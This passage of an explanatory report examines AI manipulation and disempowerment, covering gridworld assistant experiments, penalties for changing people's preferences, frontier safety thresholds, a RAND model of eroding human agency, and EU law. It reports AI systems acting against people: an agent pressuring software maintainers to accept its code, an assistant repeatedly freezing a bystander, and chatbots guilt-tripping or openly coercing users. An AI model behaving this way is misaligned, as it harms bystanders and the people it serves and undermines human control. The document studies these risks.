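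| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the square the bystander was trying to reach, couldn't pull them back, and stood on that square for the rest of the game. When the assistant that inferred the user's goal could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, it did so repeatedly. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that hindered the user. The empowering assistant had less reason to freeze anyone, because its calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random.

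The 96% figure also matters for assistance games, because they too rely on inferring one person's goal. Nobody in these grids intended to harm the bystander, but the reward did not account for them. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured was in a similar position.

Rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original goal had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned less, and with more bystanders, someone has to decide how much each counts.

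The results also depend on comparing the trained assistant with one that moves at random. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the trained one did not disempower the bystander. The same dispute arose in the withheld-help case.

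### Penalising changes in what people want

If the worry is that an agent will change a person to suit its reward, a developer can charge it for doing so. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_t \big[\, r_t - \lambda\, d(\theta_t, \theta_t^{\text{base}}) \,\big]$$

where $\theta_t$ is again the person's state of mind, as in the model of Carroll and colleagues. $\theta_t^{\text{base}}$ is the state she would be in under some baseline, $d$ is the distance between the two and $\lambda$ is the price.

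The penalty must last as long as the change in the person does. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses the agent 100 points at first and gains it 100 at every later step, for a total of $100(T-2)$ over $T$ steps. A single penalty of 1,000 points would deter the agent only if it planned 12 steps ahead or fewer. A penalty of 100 points for every step that Bob spends as a conspiracy theorist cancels the gain however far ahead the agent plans.

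Choosing the baseline is the hard part of penalising an agent for changing a person. If the baseline is the person as she was at the start, the agent is penalised whenever a language lesson gives her a taste for French novels, and it scores best with people who never change. If the baseline is the person she would have become without the agent, ordinary growth isn't penalised. But if she was already drifting towards conspiracy theories, the agent would be penalised for talking her out of them and not for letting her drift. A developer could instead use the person she ought to become, but would then be deciding what people should want.

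Estimating how someone would have changed also requires a model of how people change, and the same model would help an operator who wanted to manipulate them. Even a perfect estimate would miss some steering. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the petition, so those models would have received only a small penalty for changing opinions.

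### Thresholds for manipulation

Developers can also test a finished model, whatever goal they trained it on. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which sets capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale.

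The company calls the threshold exploratory and sets no figure for "substantially", so it is unclear whether the 15-point gap between the model and the cards in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments would count. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it, which at least distinguishes a model that manipulates effectively but rarely tries from one that tries often with little success.

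The framework classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who use the model. The suggested safeguards include user verification, account moderation and fixes for tricks that get round a model's refusals. These are sensible measures against a propagandist but would do little about a companion chatbot that had learned to make people feel guilty for leaving. Everyday flattery also falls far short of the separate threshold for misalignment, which concerns models that could evade oversight and undermine human control.

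Google DeepMind also has a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm, which covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks and misalignment, but not manipulation. When the company decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may consider that rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Each release then adds little risk compared with what is already available, even if the total risk keeps growing.

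Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a long assessment of manipulation, with independent external testing. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of that update, is favourable overall but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

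OpenAI took a different approach in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its own framework and left it to the company's rules on model behaviour and use. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers, lists Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation to the risks it tracks as a strength. It recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. Companies that operate in Europe have a further reason to assess manipulation, because the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lists it as one of four systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the law.

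Anthropic's tests of models from several companies separate the two sources of risk. In what Anthropic calls harmful compliance, a model carries out a user's harmful request. In agentic misalignment, the model acts on its own motive against the user's instructions, for instance by steering a human coworker.

A formal threshold also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports on whether models try to persuade people when asked to. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to persuade on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, and did so less often on plainly harmful topics. In the later comparison, GPT and Claude models had improved, but Gemini had got worse, even though Google was the company with the threshold.

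### Counting who decides

All these tests cover one model and one person at a time. People could also lose control gradually, through many decisions to rely on AI that each seem reasonable. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, try to measure this loss for groups in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

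A coalition is *decisive* if it gets its way whenever its members agree, and *minimal* if losing any one member would end that power. A committee of five people who decide by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, each made up of three people. If AI systems replace two of the committee's members, only one of the ten coalitions is still entirely human. If they replace a third, the AI systems can outvote the people. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

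They describe three ways people lose influence. Organisations can remove people from decisions or give AI systems a say in them, and an AI system can control the agenda by shaping which options people can consider. The cook who stands in front of the onions does this on a small scale. An assistant that leaves some hotels out of its list does it less visibly, because the traveller doesn't know what is missing.

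In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This formal condition has to be read together with the other measures, because a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all twelve jurors, and nobody would say that they had lost their agency. A small group of human rulers could also meet the condition.

The bigger weakness is that membership is a poor measure of influence. A manager who approves every recommendation from an AI system still counts as a human decision-maker. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Low override rates are hard to interpret, though, because people also stop overriding a system when its advice is good.

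Moon and Boudreaux call for *agency evaluations*, which would test how a system affects human decision-making, alongside the usual capability tests. They also want minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions, and checks on whether an organisation could still take back control. In June 2026 RAND was still developing its audits. In the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team proposes measurements that researchers could already make, such as how fast people's skills decline when they use a writing or coding assistant. Someone who can no longer do the work alone is easier to pressure by withholding help.

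### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain uses of AI outright. Two of the bans in its Article 5 concern manipulation, and they have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover both selling and using such a system, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the more general ban, a system is illegal if:

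1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation such as extreme poverty. It also applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it has no condition about informed decisions.

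Unlike most of the measures above, these bans could apply both to a malicious operator and to steering that an agent learned. An *effect* on behaviour is enough, and according to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt, because a company could argue that nobody had a purpose if the agent learned the technique in training.

Significant harm is the hardest requirement to meet. The preamble describes it as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and includes harm that builds up over time. A chatbot that persuaded someone to hand over her savings would meet this requirement, but one that used guilt to keep a user chatting for another five minutes almost certainly would not. Harm to a group also counts, though the text leaves unclear whether trivial losses to a million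 people add up to significant harm.

This law covers coercion poorly. An agent that openly blocks someone's files, or stops work until she agrees to something, reduces her options but doesn't deceive her about them. An honest threat may even leave her better informed, since she now knows what will happen if she refuses. Read literally, the general ban therefore doesn't cover open blocking, withheld help or honest threats, however much harm they do. It would cover a bluff, because a bluff is deceptive. The other ban could cover an open threat if the agent exploited the person's poverty or disability.

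A court might read the AI Act more broadly because its wording is similar to that of a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices. The directive describes undue influence as pressure from a position of power that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The court could then find that pressure alone can have this effect under the AI Act too.

The same directive may be more useful against coercion than the AI Act. It forbids businesses to use harassment, coercion or undue influence on consumers, and courts consider any threat of illegal action and any disproportionate obstacle to ending a contract. An assistant that refused to finish a paid task until the user left a favourable review would fall under it more naturally than under Article 5. But the directive protects only consumers dealing with a business, so it would not have helped the volunteer software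 maintainers whom an agent pressed to accept its code.
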